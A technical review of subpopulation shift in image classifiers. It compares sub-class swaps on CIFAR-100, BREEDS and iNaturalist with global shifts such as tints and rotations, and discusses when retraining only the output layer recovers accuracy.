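*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) swaps the sub-class under each label to study forgetting, the loss of accuracy on the first set of sub-classes after training on the second. In its example with five superclasses, the model first learns "aquatic mammals" from dolphins, "fruit and vegetables" from apples, "household electrical devices" from lamps, "trees" from maples and "vehicles 1" from bicycles. It then trains on whales, oranges, televisions, willows and motorcycles under the same five labels. Many experiments on forgetting give the network a separate output layer for each stage of training. That is impossible here because the model is not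 given the stage each picture belongs to, just as a classifier in use would not be.

A second version had six superclasses with two sub-classes each, and only the small and medium-sized mammals changed. For instance, possums and raccoons replaced foxes and porcupines. Unusually, this design shifts some labels and leaves others the same, as would happen in most real cases.

A one-for-one exchange is a severe test, because "vehicles 1" then simply means "bicycle" as far as training is concerned.

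Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, used the first three sub-classes of each superclass for training and the last two for testing. Krizhevsky lists the sub-classes alphabetically, so if they followed that list, the training sub-classes for "vehicles 1" were bicycles, buses and motorcycles, and the test sub-classes were pick-up trucks and trains. The task was anomaly detection rather than choosing among 20 labels. Given example pictures from one superclass, the model had to decide whether a new picture belonged to it by comparing the picture's features with those of the five most similar examples. The features came from frozen CLIP networks, which others had trained on captioned pictures from the web.

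Muttenthaler and colleagues scored this by how often a picture from outside the superclass ranks as more anomalous than one from inside, so guessing would score 50%. One CLIP network scored 88.5% when the examples and the test pictures covered all five sub-classes, and 73.7% with the three-two split. Another network of the same design, trained on a larger collection, fell from 98.1% to 89.7%. The shift therefore still lowers scores when the features come from large-scale training, though these scores don't measure how much of a model would have to change. A 2026 study, discussed below, also uses the three-two split for ordinary 20-way classification.

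Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, made one sub-class in each superclass rare without removing it. They kept 40% of the usual training pictures, or 200 per sub-class, and then deleted 75% of the pictures of one sub-class, leaving 50. Beavers became rare among aquatic mammals, and buses among "vehicles 1". The rare sub-class makes up 50 of the 850 training pictures under its label, or about 6%, compared with 20% in the test data. Importance weights exist because only the proportions change, and the weight for the rare sub-class is 3.4, the ratio of its target share to its source share.

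Jain and colleagues wanted to find a model's failures automatically, so they needed a weakness whose location they knew. For each superclass, they chose the sub-class on which an earlier model had performed worst. This suits their purpose, but it means that poor accuracy on buses in this split has two causes, because buses are both rare and hard to classify. Jain and colleagues add that the same deletion does more damage in some superclasses than in others. A model may need fewer pictures to tell a beaver from a bear than to tell one kind of tree from another.

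Results from these CIFAR-100 splits are hard to pool. The exchange of single sub-classes and the three-two split both introduce sub-classes that the source lacks, but the source contains one sub-class per label in the first and three in the second. Jain and colleagues' split introduces no new sub-classes.

### Larger splits from 2026

The BREEDS tasks are still in use. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), for example, includes Living-17 among its tests. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) did the most extensive recent work in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. They reran Living-17, Non-living-26 and the 25-type ImageNet split of Hendrycks and Dietterich, and added two splits of their own. All their main results come from networks trained from scratch.

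The CIFAR-100 split used three source and two target sub-classes per superclass, and ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 44.8%. On Living-17, ResNet-50 fell from 89.2% to 56.8%, close to the 2020 result. Newer designs had similar or larger drops. ConvNeXt-T, a modernised convolutional network, fell from 89.4% to 57.3%, and a vision transformer, a design that normally needs much more training data, fell from 79.8% to 42.5%.

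Accuracy fell much less on Su and colleagues' other new split, by 7 to 13 points depending on the network. The split uses iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with a biological taxonomy. They took 25 orders (the rank above family) as superclasses and divided the species in each, for a total of 3,427 species in the source and as many in the target. The superclasses are biological groups that nobody had to repair by hand, but the source also has about 137 species per superclass on average, compared with two breeds or species in Living-17 and one in a CIFAR-100 exchange.

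The number of source sub-classes seems to explain much of the difference. It ranges from 1 to 117 in the 25-type ImageNet split, because Su and colleagues kept the original imbalance. ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 96.0% on "dog", which has 117 source sub-classes, and from 95.7% to 90.0% on "wheeled vehicle", which has 27. On "big cat", which has three, it fell from 96.0% to 5.3%, perhaps also because the model can wrongly choose the task's separate "cat" label. The pattern has exceptions, since accuracy fell to 49.7% on "vegetable", which has 11 source sub-classes, but only to 82.0% on "amphibian", which has eight.

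Superclasses such as dogs and big cats differ in more than their number of sub-classes. To isolate the effect of that number, Su and colleagues fixed the number of training pictures per superclass and varied only how many sub-classes the pictures came from. Accuracy on the target rose with the number of sub-classes, from 26.1% with one to 35.9% with two, 44.4% with three and 45.8% with four. Accuracy on the source rose by only six points over the same range.

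The drops of 30 or 40 points on older benchmarks are typical of models that learned each label from a handful of sub-groups. We shouldn't expect the same drop from a model trained on dozens of kinds of vehicle and then tested on a new one.

Su and colleagues also compared the shift with image corruption, such as noise and blur. For each dataset except CIFAR-100, they adjusted the corruption's strength until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it did on the new sub-classes. Corruption lowered the network's average confidence, the probability it assigns to its own prediction, by 17.3 points, while new sub-classes lowered it by 9.9. On the Living-17 target, the network was right 57% of the time, but its average confidence was 84%. An engineer who watches for falling confidence would therefore be more likely to notice a camera fault than a new kind of vehicle.

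### What the constructions control

In a BREEDS task, source and target come from one dataset, so the same people collected and labelled both by the same procedure, and the experimenter changes only which sub-classes appear. The sub-class of every picture is recorded, and the numbers of pictures are balanced. By contrast, if a hospital's model fails at a second hospital, the cause could be the patients, the scanner or the way doctors record diagnoses. The ImageNet split of Hendrycks and Dietterich is less controlled than BREEDS because its source sub-classes belong to ImageNet-1K and its target sub-classes do not, so any difference in how the two sets were made is mixed in with the shift.

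Even within one dataset, swapping sub-classes changes the background as well as the object. Polar bears tend to stand on snow, unlike sloth bears, and trains appear with tracks and stations. A network that relied on backgrounds would fail on the target mainly because the background had changed, and accuracy alone does not distinguish this from a failure to recognize the shape of the new bears or trains.

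Despite the repairs, some superclasses still group classes by meaning rather than by appearance. Non-living-26 includes the vegetable "squash" as a superclass and counts a parking meter as a timepiece. Entity-30 lists "maillot", a swimsuit or a pair of tights, as footwear, and a model that learned "footwear" from maillots and three kinds of shoe must then recognise knee pads as footwear too. On such items, the answer marked wrong may be the reasonable one. Other items have the opposite problem, because their source and target classes are too similar. Entity-13 puts "corn" in the source and "ear" in the target, although many pictures of either could show the same cob.

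Santurkar and colleagues found that accuracy on the source was fairly uniform across superclasses, but the drop on the target varied widely. They suggest that some superclasses may be broader by construction, or that models may be more sensitive to changes in some of them, but their data do not distinguish between these explanations. An average over superclasses can therefore hide a few near-total failures among many mild ones, as the dogs and big cats show.

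CIFAR-100 is also limited by its low resolution. Its images have about a fiftieth as many pixels as those in the BREEDS tasks, and Su and colleagues treat it as a sanity check rather than a main benchmark. Resolution is probably not the main cause of the drops, since ResNet-18 has a similar drop on the full-size images of Non-living-26 (38 points, against 40 on CIFAR-100). The dataset is also hard to extend with new sub-classes from the same source. *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs* (2026) reports that the creators of the larger collection behind CIFAR-100 withdrew it in 2020 after finding offensive images and derogatory categories.

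Most studies also report results for only one division of the sub-classes. There are ten ways to choose two target sub-classes out of five, so the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 allow 10²⁰ possible divisions. Su and colleagues repeated their training with different starting values but the same division, so it is unclear how much their results depend on that division. The experiment with easier and harder splits suggests that the effect could be large.

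Finally, the target sub-classes are new to a model only if it was not trained on them earlier. The BREEDS tasks take both source and target sub-classes from ImageNet-1K, so any network pretrained on that dataset has already trained on the target's polar bears and school buses, under their own labels. Santurkar and colleagues and Su and colleagues avoided this problem by training from random initial weights, but few engineers would now deploy such networks. The Hendrycks and Dietterich split avoids it for networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K, because none of the split's target sub-classes are among that dataset's classes. For a network trained on pictures from across the web, no split of a public dataset can guarantee that the sub-group is new.

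## The argument that a sub-group swap needs a larger change than a global shift

Ji and colleagues did not spell out why a swap of sub-groups should need a larger change to the model than a red tint. The most natural argument for the claim runs in four steps:

1. A global shift applies one map to every input, whatever its label.
2. If that map can be undone, a single correction near the input gives every class its old features back.
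3. No single map turns bicycles into buses and also mice into rabbits.
4. The model therefore has to learn new features class by class.

The argument works well for a red tint but is weaker for other global shifts. Its fourth step follows only if the old features fail on the new sub-groups.

### Correcting a red tint

The networks in the 2024 benchmark begin with a convolution, a layer that slides small filters across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the nearby pixel values by its weights, sums the products and adds a constant, its *bias*. The results from one filter form a *channel*, and this first convolution produces 64 channels.

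Write b_j for the bias of filter j and R_j for the sum of its weights on red values. Adding 30 to every red value raises channel j by 30R_j at every position, so the tint disappears if the bias becomes

b_j′ = b_j − 30R_j.

For example, if a filter's red weights add up to 0.2, its channel rises by 6 and its bias has to fall by 6. After 64 such subtractions, the layers above receive the same numbers as before the shift. This restores the old features for every class, even one with no tinted training examples. All 64 corrections follow from one unknown, the amount of added red.

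The correction is slightly wrong in two cases. First, convolutions usually pad the edge of an image with zeros, and the tint does not change these zeros. With 3 × 3 filters, this affects the outermost ring of pixels, or 124 of the 1,024 positions in a CIFAR image. Second, if the file format caps values at 255, every red value above 225 becomes 255, and no later layer can separate them.

The table compares this correction with larger ones in a ResNet-18 with 20 labels. The third row is a hypothetical case in which all 20 labels get new sub-groups. In this case, each label needs one feature that the network lacks, and the layer below already computes everything needed to build that feature.

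| Change | Numbers to adjust | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Biases of the first convolution | 64 | 0.0006% |
| Output layer (512 × 20 weights and 20 constants) | 10,260 | 0.09% |
| One new feature per label in the last convolution (20 × 4,608 weights) | 92,160 | 0.8% |
| Every layer | about 11 million | 100% |

Retraining the output layer adjusts 160 times as many parameters as the tint correction, but neither change supplies a feature that distinguishes a bus from a streetcar. On these assumptions, the swap requires adjusting 1,440 times as many parameters as the tint correction, not counting new output weights, but still less than a hundredth of the network's parameters. The number could be far higher if the layers below also lack the features needed to build the new one.

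Experiments with *batch normalisation* suggest that a small change can often correct a global shift. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a stored mean from each channel and divides by a stored standard deviation, both estimated during training. A tint moves a channel's mean by a constant, so replacing the stored mean with the mean on tinted images removes the tint, again apart from edges and clipping. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) proposed re-estimating these statistics from unlabelled test images, with the old values as a starting point. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, tested the idea on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 83.6% with no labels and no change to any weight. The same network reached 94.8% on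 clean images, so the correction was incomplete. On ImageNetV2, a second collection of photographs for the ImageNet labels, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 60.9%.

### Two propositions about two-layer networks

Lee and colleagues proved a version of the second step for a very simple network, f(x) = v · φ(Bx), where B is the matrix of first-layer weights, φ replaces negative numbers with zero, and v is the list of output weights. The network outputs a number instead of a label, and they assume that it fits the source perfectly.

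Their Proposition 1 concerns a change to the inputs. Suppose that every target input is x′ = Ax for some invertible matrix A, and that its correct output is the same as before. Changing the first layer to B′ = BA⁻¹ then gives

B′x′ = BA⁻¹Ax = Bx,

so the rest of the network receives what it always did and the error is zero. Retraining only the output weights can fail. Let A reverse the sign of every input, and suppose that all the entries of Bx were positive in the source. They are now all negative, φ turns them into zeros, and the network's output is zero whatever the output weights are.

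Proposition 2 covers the case where the inputs stay the same and every correct output is multiplied by t. Multiplying the output weights v by t then solves the problem exactly. Retraining only the first layer can fail. If t is −1 and all the output weights are positive, the network would have to produce negative numbers, but its output is a sum of non-negative numbers with positive weights, which is never negative.

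The network has no biases, so adding 30 to the red values is not of the form Ax. We can fix this by giving every input an extra entry that always equals 1, because A can then add 30 times that entry to each red value. Gaussian blur is another special case, though in practice undoing a strong blur also magnifies any noise in the image.

Neither proposition covers a swap of sub-groups. Both apply only when every target example is a source example with its input or output altered by a fixed rule, and replacing bicycles with buses does not fit that condition because an image of a bus is not an image of a bicycle transformed by a matrix. The paper's Theorem 1 comes closer, since half of its target inputs lie outside the source, and it belongs with the experiments on which layers to train.

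The propositions also do not establish which shifts need larger repairs. With 3,072 pixel values and 512 hidden units, BA⁻¹ may differ from B in all 1.6 million entries, while the repair in Proposition 2 changes 512 numbers. The sign reversal shows that changing only the output layer can fail to repair a global shift, so the failure of linear probing on a target is not evidence that the target contains new sub-groups.

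### Global shifts that are hard to correct

Some global shifts destroy information. Lee and colleagues mention pixelation, which replaces each small square of pixels with a single colour. Pixelation is linear, but many pictures produce the same pixelated picture, so A has no inverse and Proposition 1 does not apply.

Random noise has no inverse either, because the same rule generates it for every image but the values drawn differ. The noise that Ji and colleagues used averages −0.5 per colour value. A network can correct for that average by adding 0.5, but it cannot remove the rest of the noise. They deliberately kept the noise faint, because with heavy corruption accuracy was low even for models trained on many corrupted images. No adaptation method can recover what the images no longer contain, so when corruption is that heavy it makes little sense to ask how large a change the shift needs.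 A fairer comparison is with an oracle, which has to work with the same damaged images.

Rotating a square picture by 30 degrees inside a fixed square frame also loses information. It cuts off the picture's corners, about 15% of its area, and leaves black triangles in the corners of the frame.

Rotation also shows that a global shift can require changes in many layers. A pixel at the middle of one edge of a CIFAR image moves by about eight positions, but a 3 × 3 filter reaches only one position in each direction, so no setting of the first convolution can move the pixel back. Rotating the first layer's filters would produce roughly the right values, but in a rotated arrangement. The second layer's filters are fitted to the old arrangement, so they would need rotating too, and so on up to the point near the output where the network averages over all positions. Proposition 1 avoids this difficulty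 because its first layer connects every pixel to every hidden unit. An engineer could also add a step that rotates each image back before it enters the network, with the angle as its only parameter. Adding this step would be a tiny change, whereas fine-tuning the existing layers to handle the rotation may require a very large one.

A correction that treats all positions alike can fail even when a shift is global by this report's definition. Burns and Steinhardt blacked out the border of every CIFAR-10 image, leaving only the central quarter visible. Accuracy was 65.0% with the old batch normalisation statistics and 52.5% with new ones. The black pixels had lowered the channel averages, so the new statistics rescaled the centre, which had not changed.

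### Whether a swap needs new features

Taken literally, the third step is false, because a single map from pictures to pictures can describe the swap: "If the picture shows a bicycle, replace it with a bus; if it shows a mouse, replace it with a rabbit." This map is useless for adaptation because reversing it requires recognising the bus, which the model cannot do. By contrast, subtracting 30 from the red values undoes a tint without any knowledge of what the picture shows. The third step should therefore be that no map that ignores the picture's content can undo the swap.

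Applying the same correction to every input, regardless of its content, can even reduce accuracy when only the proportions of sub-groups change. Burns and Steinhardt give an example with one feature and two labels, in which the model predicts the first label when the feature is below zero. In the source, half of that label's examples have values around −9 and half around −1, each with a spread of 1. In the target, the shares become three quarters and one quarter, while each sub-group stays where it was. The model needs no correction and still classifies 96% of the label's examples correctly. But the label's average has dropped from −5 to −7, and rescaling the target to match the source's mean and variance moves the smaller sub-group from around −1 to around 1.9. Almost all of it is now on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy on the label drops to 76%.

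The fourth step has a larger gap. A model can classify a bus correctly without giving it the features of a bicycle, as long as the output layer scores the bus's features higher for "vehicles 1" than for the other 19 labels. The old features may already be enough for that. In the benchmark's sequence, the small mammals are mice and shrews at first, and hamsters are the first addition. A network that has learned to respond to fur, small ears and a rounded back may need no new features for a hamster. Buses have much less in common with bicycles and motorcycles. The dogs in the 2026 ImageNet tests are an extreme case, since accuracy on new kinds barely fell.

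A single new feature could also serve several classes. A feature for tyres, for example, could help with buses, pick-up trucks and tractors, which fall under two different labels in CIFAR-100. A swap across 20 labels could require anywhere from no new features to well over 20, and we can't tell from the argument how many. The argument does establish that a swap can need new features for every label, whereas an invertible tint cannot.

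### Rotations that depend on the label

The benchmark's label-dependent rotation combines two ordinary rotations in opposite directions, but the correct inverse depends on the label, which is unknown when the model classifies a picture.

However, there are only two candidate inverses, and the model needs one piece of information to choose between them. It could also avoid the choice by learning features for both orientations. Either way, labels that turn in the same direction share a correction, so training on tilted trucks can help the network recognize tilted ships if both turn the same way. In this respect the shift is much closer to a global rotation than to a swap, where 20 labels may involve 20 unrelated changes.

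The shift can even make the task easier. Ji and colleagues point out that the black corners are positioned differently for the two directions of rotation unless the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees. A network can use the corners to detect the direction, which rules out some of the labels. This advantage disappears in the last step of their sequence, when the rotation reaches 90 degrees and the corners are no longer black.

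So a shift does not require a large change to the model just because it depends on the label. The number of separate corrections seems to matter more, along with whether the model can use the picture to select the right one.

### What "larger" can mean

The tint clearly requires fewer trainable parameters than a swap that needs new features, but the count depends on where one may add parameters. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) studied networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations and had to adapt to new geometries. Re-fitting the output statistics was not enough. Freezing every old weight and adding small modules, with 5% as many parameters as the original network, brought the error to 0.0412, compared with 0.0387 for full fine-tuning. Although these figures come from a single draw of the data, they show that a network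 can combine its old features in new ways without changing any of its old weights, so a network that needs new features does not necessarily need most of its weights retrained.

Ranking the shifts by how many layers must change gives a different order. The tint requires changing one layer, a rotation may require changing nearly all of them, and a swap could require changing one block or several. Lee and colleagues' experiments with surgical fine-tuning are directly relevant to the swap.

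Distance moved in weight space is harder to interpret. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) argues that the parameters that rescale and shift a network's features move in proportion to the shift in the data. If so, which shift needs the larger change depends on how one measures the data. By Ji and colleagues' pixel-based measure, where 1 is the distance between two samples from the same distribution, three doses of red tint put the source at 1.54 from the target, and changing the sub-classes put it at 1.01. A network whose parameters tracked pixel distance would therefore move further for the tint. The size of the change also depends on which parameters are counted. If the 64 biases start near zero, the tint correction is very large relative to their original size but negligible relative to the whole network.

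Syed and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, using models that control robots. In simulation, a new appearance that included a warm tint and noise mainly changed the parameters of the vision encoder, which processes camera images. Unfamiliar objects changed the parameters of both the vision encoder and the action head, which produces the movements. All five models followed this pattern. On a real robot arm, their method assigned 37 million trainable parameters to a change of lighting and 60 million to replacing the kettle with other teapots, out of 7.5 billion in the model.

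This supports the claim that new kinds of object need a larger change, but only modestly. A teapot of a different shape needs a different grip, and classification has no counterpart to that. The method also sets its budgets from an estimate of how far each region would move and doesn't search for the smallest budget that works. A correction also needs more parameters in a wide layer than in a narrow one. Syed and colleagues add that a region with a lot of capacity can move far to compensate for errors that arise elsewhere.

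The amount of target data needed may be the most useful measure in practice. Suppose an engineer has 100 labelled target images, five for each of 20 labels. If the shift is a red tint, all 100 images help to estimate the tint and the labels are hardly necessary, whereas after a swap only five images show the new vehicles. Lee and colleagues stress that freezing layers helps because target data are scarce, and that with plentiful data it is better to train more layers. If an experiment finds that a small change is enough, that result therefore applies to the sample size tested.

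### Whether learning from one class helps the others

The comparison of sample sizes assumes that a correction for a global shift, learned from some classes, will also apply to the rest. This is certain when only the 64 biases are trained, because they act on every image. When all layers are trained, the network could instead learn a separate correction for each class.

Several experiments suggest that the lesson carries over. *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021) trained networks on transformed images of some objects and tested them on transformed images of objects from new classes. The networks chose correctly among five options about 90% of the time for every transformation except a change of viewpoint, where they were right about 70% of the time. As few as 50 training objects from 10 classes were enough. The exception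 fits the argument, because moving the camera around an object reveals hidden parts that depend on the object, so no fixed map on pixels can reproduce the change.

Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, took a network trained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned it on half the classes in a new style, such as sketches or cartoons. To test the features alone, they assigned each picture to the class with the nearest average features. By this measure, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the omitted classes from 32.5% to 50.5%. The accuracy of the network's own predictions for those classes fell from 23.8% to 3.5%, because fine-tuning had made its scores for the other classes too high. Adding a single constant, estimated without any examples of the omitted classes, to the scores for those classes raised accuracy on them to 54.0%, but lowered accuracy on the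 classes used for fine-tuning from 81.3% to 60.1%.

Mai and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on a network with two linear layers. One step of gradient descent changes the features z of a picture x to

z − (η/N) Σᵢ gᵢ (xᵢ · x),

where the sum runs over the N training pictures xᵢ, η is the step size, and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of xᵢ. The product xᵢ · x is large when the two pictures are similar. Training on one class therefore changes the features of similar classes most, and this helps if the shift has affected them in the same way. The benefit was indeed smaller when the fine-tuning classes were all dogs or all animals and the omitted ones included televisions and trucks.

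For a swap, the formula gives little reason to expect that training on one label will help a distant one. Pictures of buses and rabbits share few details, so a direction that improves the features of a bus need not improve those of a rabbit. Training on buses could even do harm, because it would also move the features of streetcars, which look similar but have a different label.

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (*Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, 2022) found much less sharing between classes than the argument requires, even for a global change. They trained networks on handwritten Japanese characters, each rotated by a random angle, with 4,828 examples of the most common character and five of the rarest. The networks learned to ignore rotation for the common characters, but their predictions for rare characters changed considerably when those characters were rotated. The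 same happened with changes to the background and stroke thickness. Sampling the rare characters more often during training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The difference from the other results may come from how many classes the networks learned the transformation from. The most common character made up 61% of Zhou and colleagues' training data. *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories* (2020) found that the more categories appeared transformed in training, the better networks handled the transformation on new categories. Tolerating every angle is also harder to learn than correcting for one fixed tint. Still, even when a shift applies the same map to every input, a trained network may not learn one correction for all classes. If it doesn't, a global shift loses much of its advantage over a swap.

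None of these experiments tested sharing under a swap. One could replace the sub-groups under all 20 labels of CIFAR-100, fine-tune on the new sub-groups of ten labels, and measure whether the features for the new sub-groups of the other ten labels improve. If the fourth step of the argument is right, they should improve little or not at all. Repeating the test with a red tint instead of a swap should produce a large improvement.

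## When retraining the output layer is enough and when it is not

Linear probing leaves the features unchanged, so whether it can work after a swap of sub-groups depends on the geometry of those features, and the condition can be stated exactly.

### The separability test

Take a target picture with features z and correct label y. The output layer gets it right if y scores higher than every other label c:

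(w_y − w_c) · z + (b_y − b_c) > 0 for every c ≠ y.

Linear probing can label every target picture correctly only if one set of weights and constants satisfies all these inequalities. If such a set exists, the features are *linearly separable* by label.

Retraining the output layer fails most simply when two new sub-groups with different labels have identical features. Suppose the source has bicycles and motorcycles as "vehicles 1" and rockets as "vehicles 2". A feature for handlebars and another for a pointed nose are enough to label the source perfectly. The target instead has buses and streetcars, neither of which has either feature.

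| Sub-group | Label | Handlebars | Pointed nose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles, motorcycles (source) | vehicles 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rockets (source) | vehicles 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Buses (target) | vehicles 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Streetcars (target) | vehicles 2 | 0 | 0 |

For buses and streetcars, the weights multiply zeros, so each label's score is its constant b. The model therefore gives every picture of both kinds the label with the larger constant. If the two kinds are equally common, accuracy is 50% whatever the weights, and more labelled pictures would not raise it. The average training loss cannot fall below ln 2, about 0.69, which is the loss for giving each label a probability of one half.

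Features can also differ between sub-groups and still fail the test. Suppose the only useful feature is length, with a value of 1 for buses, 2 for streetcars and 3 for trains. Buses and trains are in "vehicles 1", but streetcars are not. With one feature and two labels, an output layer can only split the lengths at a single point, so it must get at least one of the three wrong. One more layer would solve the problem by computing how far the length is from 2.

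The difference between two labels' scores is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so its value at the average of several pictures' features is the average of its values at those pictures. If "vehicles 1" scores higher than the other label for both buses and trains, it must also score higher at their average, which is where the streetcars are. In general, an output layer must make mistakes whenever some weighted average of the features under one label coincides with a weighted average of those under another. For two labels and a finite set of pictures, if no such averages coincide, some output layer classifies every picture correctly.

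Passing this test can mean little when the sample is small. With 512 features, an output layer can usually fit any labelling of up to 513 pictures, including a random one. An engineer with 100 labelled target pictures can therefore almost always reach perfect accuracy on them, and can judge the features only by testing on new target pictures.

Long training makes the features of all examples with the same label bunch together around one point, an effect called *neural collapse*. Complete collapse would make a network fail the test badly, but Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found that the bunching is less complete than it looks. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five, trained a network on the five labels until it converged, and recovered the original ten classes by clustering its features. So a network can keep distinctions that its labels don't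 make. But all ten classes were in its training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the features of buses and streetcars would separate in a network trained on neither.

### Output layers retrained on new sub-classes

In 2020, Santurkar and colleagues tried linear probing on their four ImageNet tasks. They retrained the output layer of source-trained networks on the target's training pictures, for 40,000 steps of 128 pictures each. The networks ranged from AlexNet, a 2012 design, to DenseNet-121. The table gives target accuracy for ResNet-50. The last column is for a network that had *adversarial training* on the source, meaning that each training picture was altered slightly in the way that most increased the loss.

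| Task | Before retraining | After retraining | Share of the drop recovered | After retraining, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 62.5% | 79.3% | 58% | 80.1% |
| Entity-30 | 51.2% | 77.6% | 69% | 78.9% |
| Living-17 | 58.2% | 86.0% | 81% | 87.2% |
| Non-living-26 | 41.8% | 76.6% | 75% | 78.8% |

More than half of the drop, and about four fifths of it on Living-17, came from wrong weights on features the network already had. Those features worked surprisingly well, given that the network learned them without any pictures of the new sub-classes. This weakens the argument that a swap forces the model to learn new features for each class.

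Retraining the output layer did not recover all of the lost accuracy. Networks trained end to end on the target were more accurate, and the retrained ResNet-50 stayed 6 to 12 points below its own accuracy on the source. Target data were plentiful, so the remaining gap probably comes from missing features rather than a shortage of examples. If anything, the experiment understates the gap, because Santurkar and colleagues chose among 13 learning rates by accuracy on the test pictures, which slightly inflates the retrained networks' accuracy.

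Retraining the output layers removed most of the difference in target accuracy between the easier and harder splits of the same tasks. Moving the target sub-classes further from the source therefore made the old output-layer weights much worse without making the features noticeably worse. This suggests that the need for new features does not always grow in proportion to how unfamiliar a sub-group is.

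Accuracy before adaptation is a poor guide to feature quality. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 both scored 58.2% on the Living-17 target and about 42% on Non-living-26. After retraining, ResNet-50 scored about three points higher than ResNet-18 on each. Its output layer could use 2,048 features, compared with 512 for ResNet-18.

Adversarial training gives another example. On Living-17, it left ResNet-50 slightly less accurate on the target before retraining (56.0%), but retraining the output layer raised this to 87.2%, less than four points below the network's source accuracy of 90.8%. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training pushes networks towards features that transfer better to similar data, but the evidence is weak. After retraining, ResNet-50's advantage over ordinary training was between 0.8 and 2.3 points, with overlapping confidence intervals on every task. With alterations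 twice as large, the advantage remained only on Entity-30. In ResNet-18, adversarial training lowered retrained accuracy on all four tasks.

The damage was much larger in the other direction. A ResNet-18 trained on pictures repainted to hide their texture reached only 72.7% on Living-17 after retraining, compared with 83.4% after ordinary training. Texture seems to help distinguish these animals, and once training had reduced the network's use of it, new output weights could not restore that use.

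### Misleading cues

Two years later, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reported much better results for the same operation. "Spurious correlations" are cues that go with a label in the source but have nothing to do with it. In their main example, Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures made by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 95% show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. The smallest of the four combinations of bird and background has 56 pictures.

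A network trained in the ordinary way learns to use the background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the lopsided data, then replaced its output layer with one fitted on a small set in which all four combinations were equally common. To use more of the available data, they fitted the new layer ten times on different balanced samples and averaged the weights. *Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever sub-group the model handles worst, rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, where blond men make up 1% of the data.

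This matched or came close to the best methods of the time, which retrained the whole network. However, average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. A drop is expected when a model stops using a cue that works for most of the pictures.

To find out why retraining only the output layer was enough, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which bird and background were correlated to different degrees. They tested each network on ordinary pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

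| Training pictures with matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row had no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water in its training data, and on ordinary pictures it was right less than half the time on its worst group. When the background was removed, it recognised the birds almost as well as a network trained on balanced data. Its features for birds were good, but its output layer gave too much weight to features for water and trees.

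By the mixture definition, a waterbird on land is a new sub-group for that network, just as a bus is for a network trained on two-wheelers. So a sub-group's absence from the source does not determine whether retraining the output layer is enough. A waterbird on land combines things the network already has features for, while a bus is not a combination of a bicycle and a motorcycle. I expect output-layer retraining to do well on a swap to the extent that the new sub-group recombines familiar parts. The partial recovery on the BREEDS tasks is at least consistent with this, since a polar bear has much in common with a sloth bear.

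The features behind this result may have come from pretraining, since ImageNet includes many kinds of bird. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test on networks without pretraining, using pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and an image that was harder to classify in the bottom half. The bottom image determined the label, but the top digit agreed with it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training pictures. At 100%, the networks relied entirely on the top digit and scored 0% on the worst group. Retraining the output layer still let them classify the bottom image well when it showed other digits or clothes, but not when it showed cars and trucks. If an easy cue predicts the label in every training picture and the alternative is hard to learn, the network may never learn the alternative.

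Swapping sub-groups can easily create that situation, since handlebars may be enough to classify every source picture of "vehicles 1". *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) makes a broader objection, calling it a tenuous assumption that networks learn the true and misleading features together and only weight them wrongly in the last layer.

Retraining the output layer can fall short even when the problem is reliance on a cue, such as texture. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet on pictures whose shape and texture point to different labels, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The model classified them by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the output layer on repainted pictures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

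Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the kinds of shift directly in *Change is Hard*. They kept the features from ordinary training and refitted the output layer on rebalanced source data for 12 image and text datasets. Worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points on datasets with misleading cues, but fell by 0.4 on those with sub-groups missing from the source, one of which was Living-17. This was a harder test than the BREEDS one because it used no labelled target pictures of the missing sub-groups. In BREEDS, such pictures raised ResNet-50's accuracy on Living-17 by 28 points. The network may well contain useful features for new kinds of bear, but rebalancing the data on familiar kinds does not identify those features.

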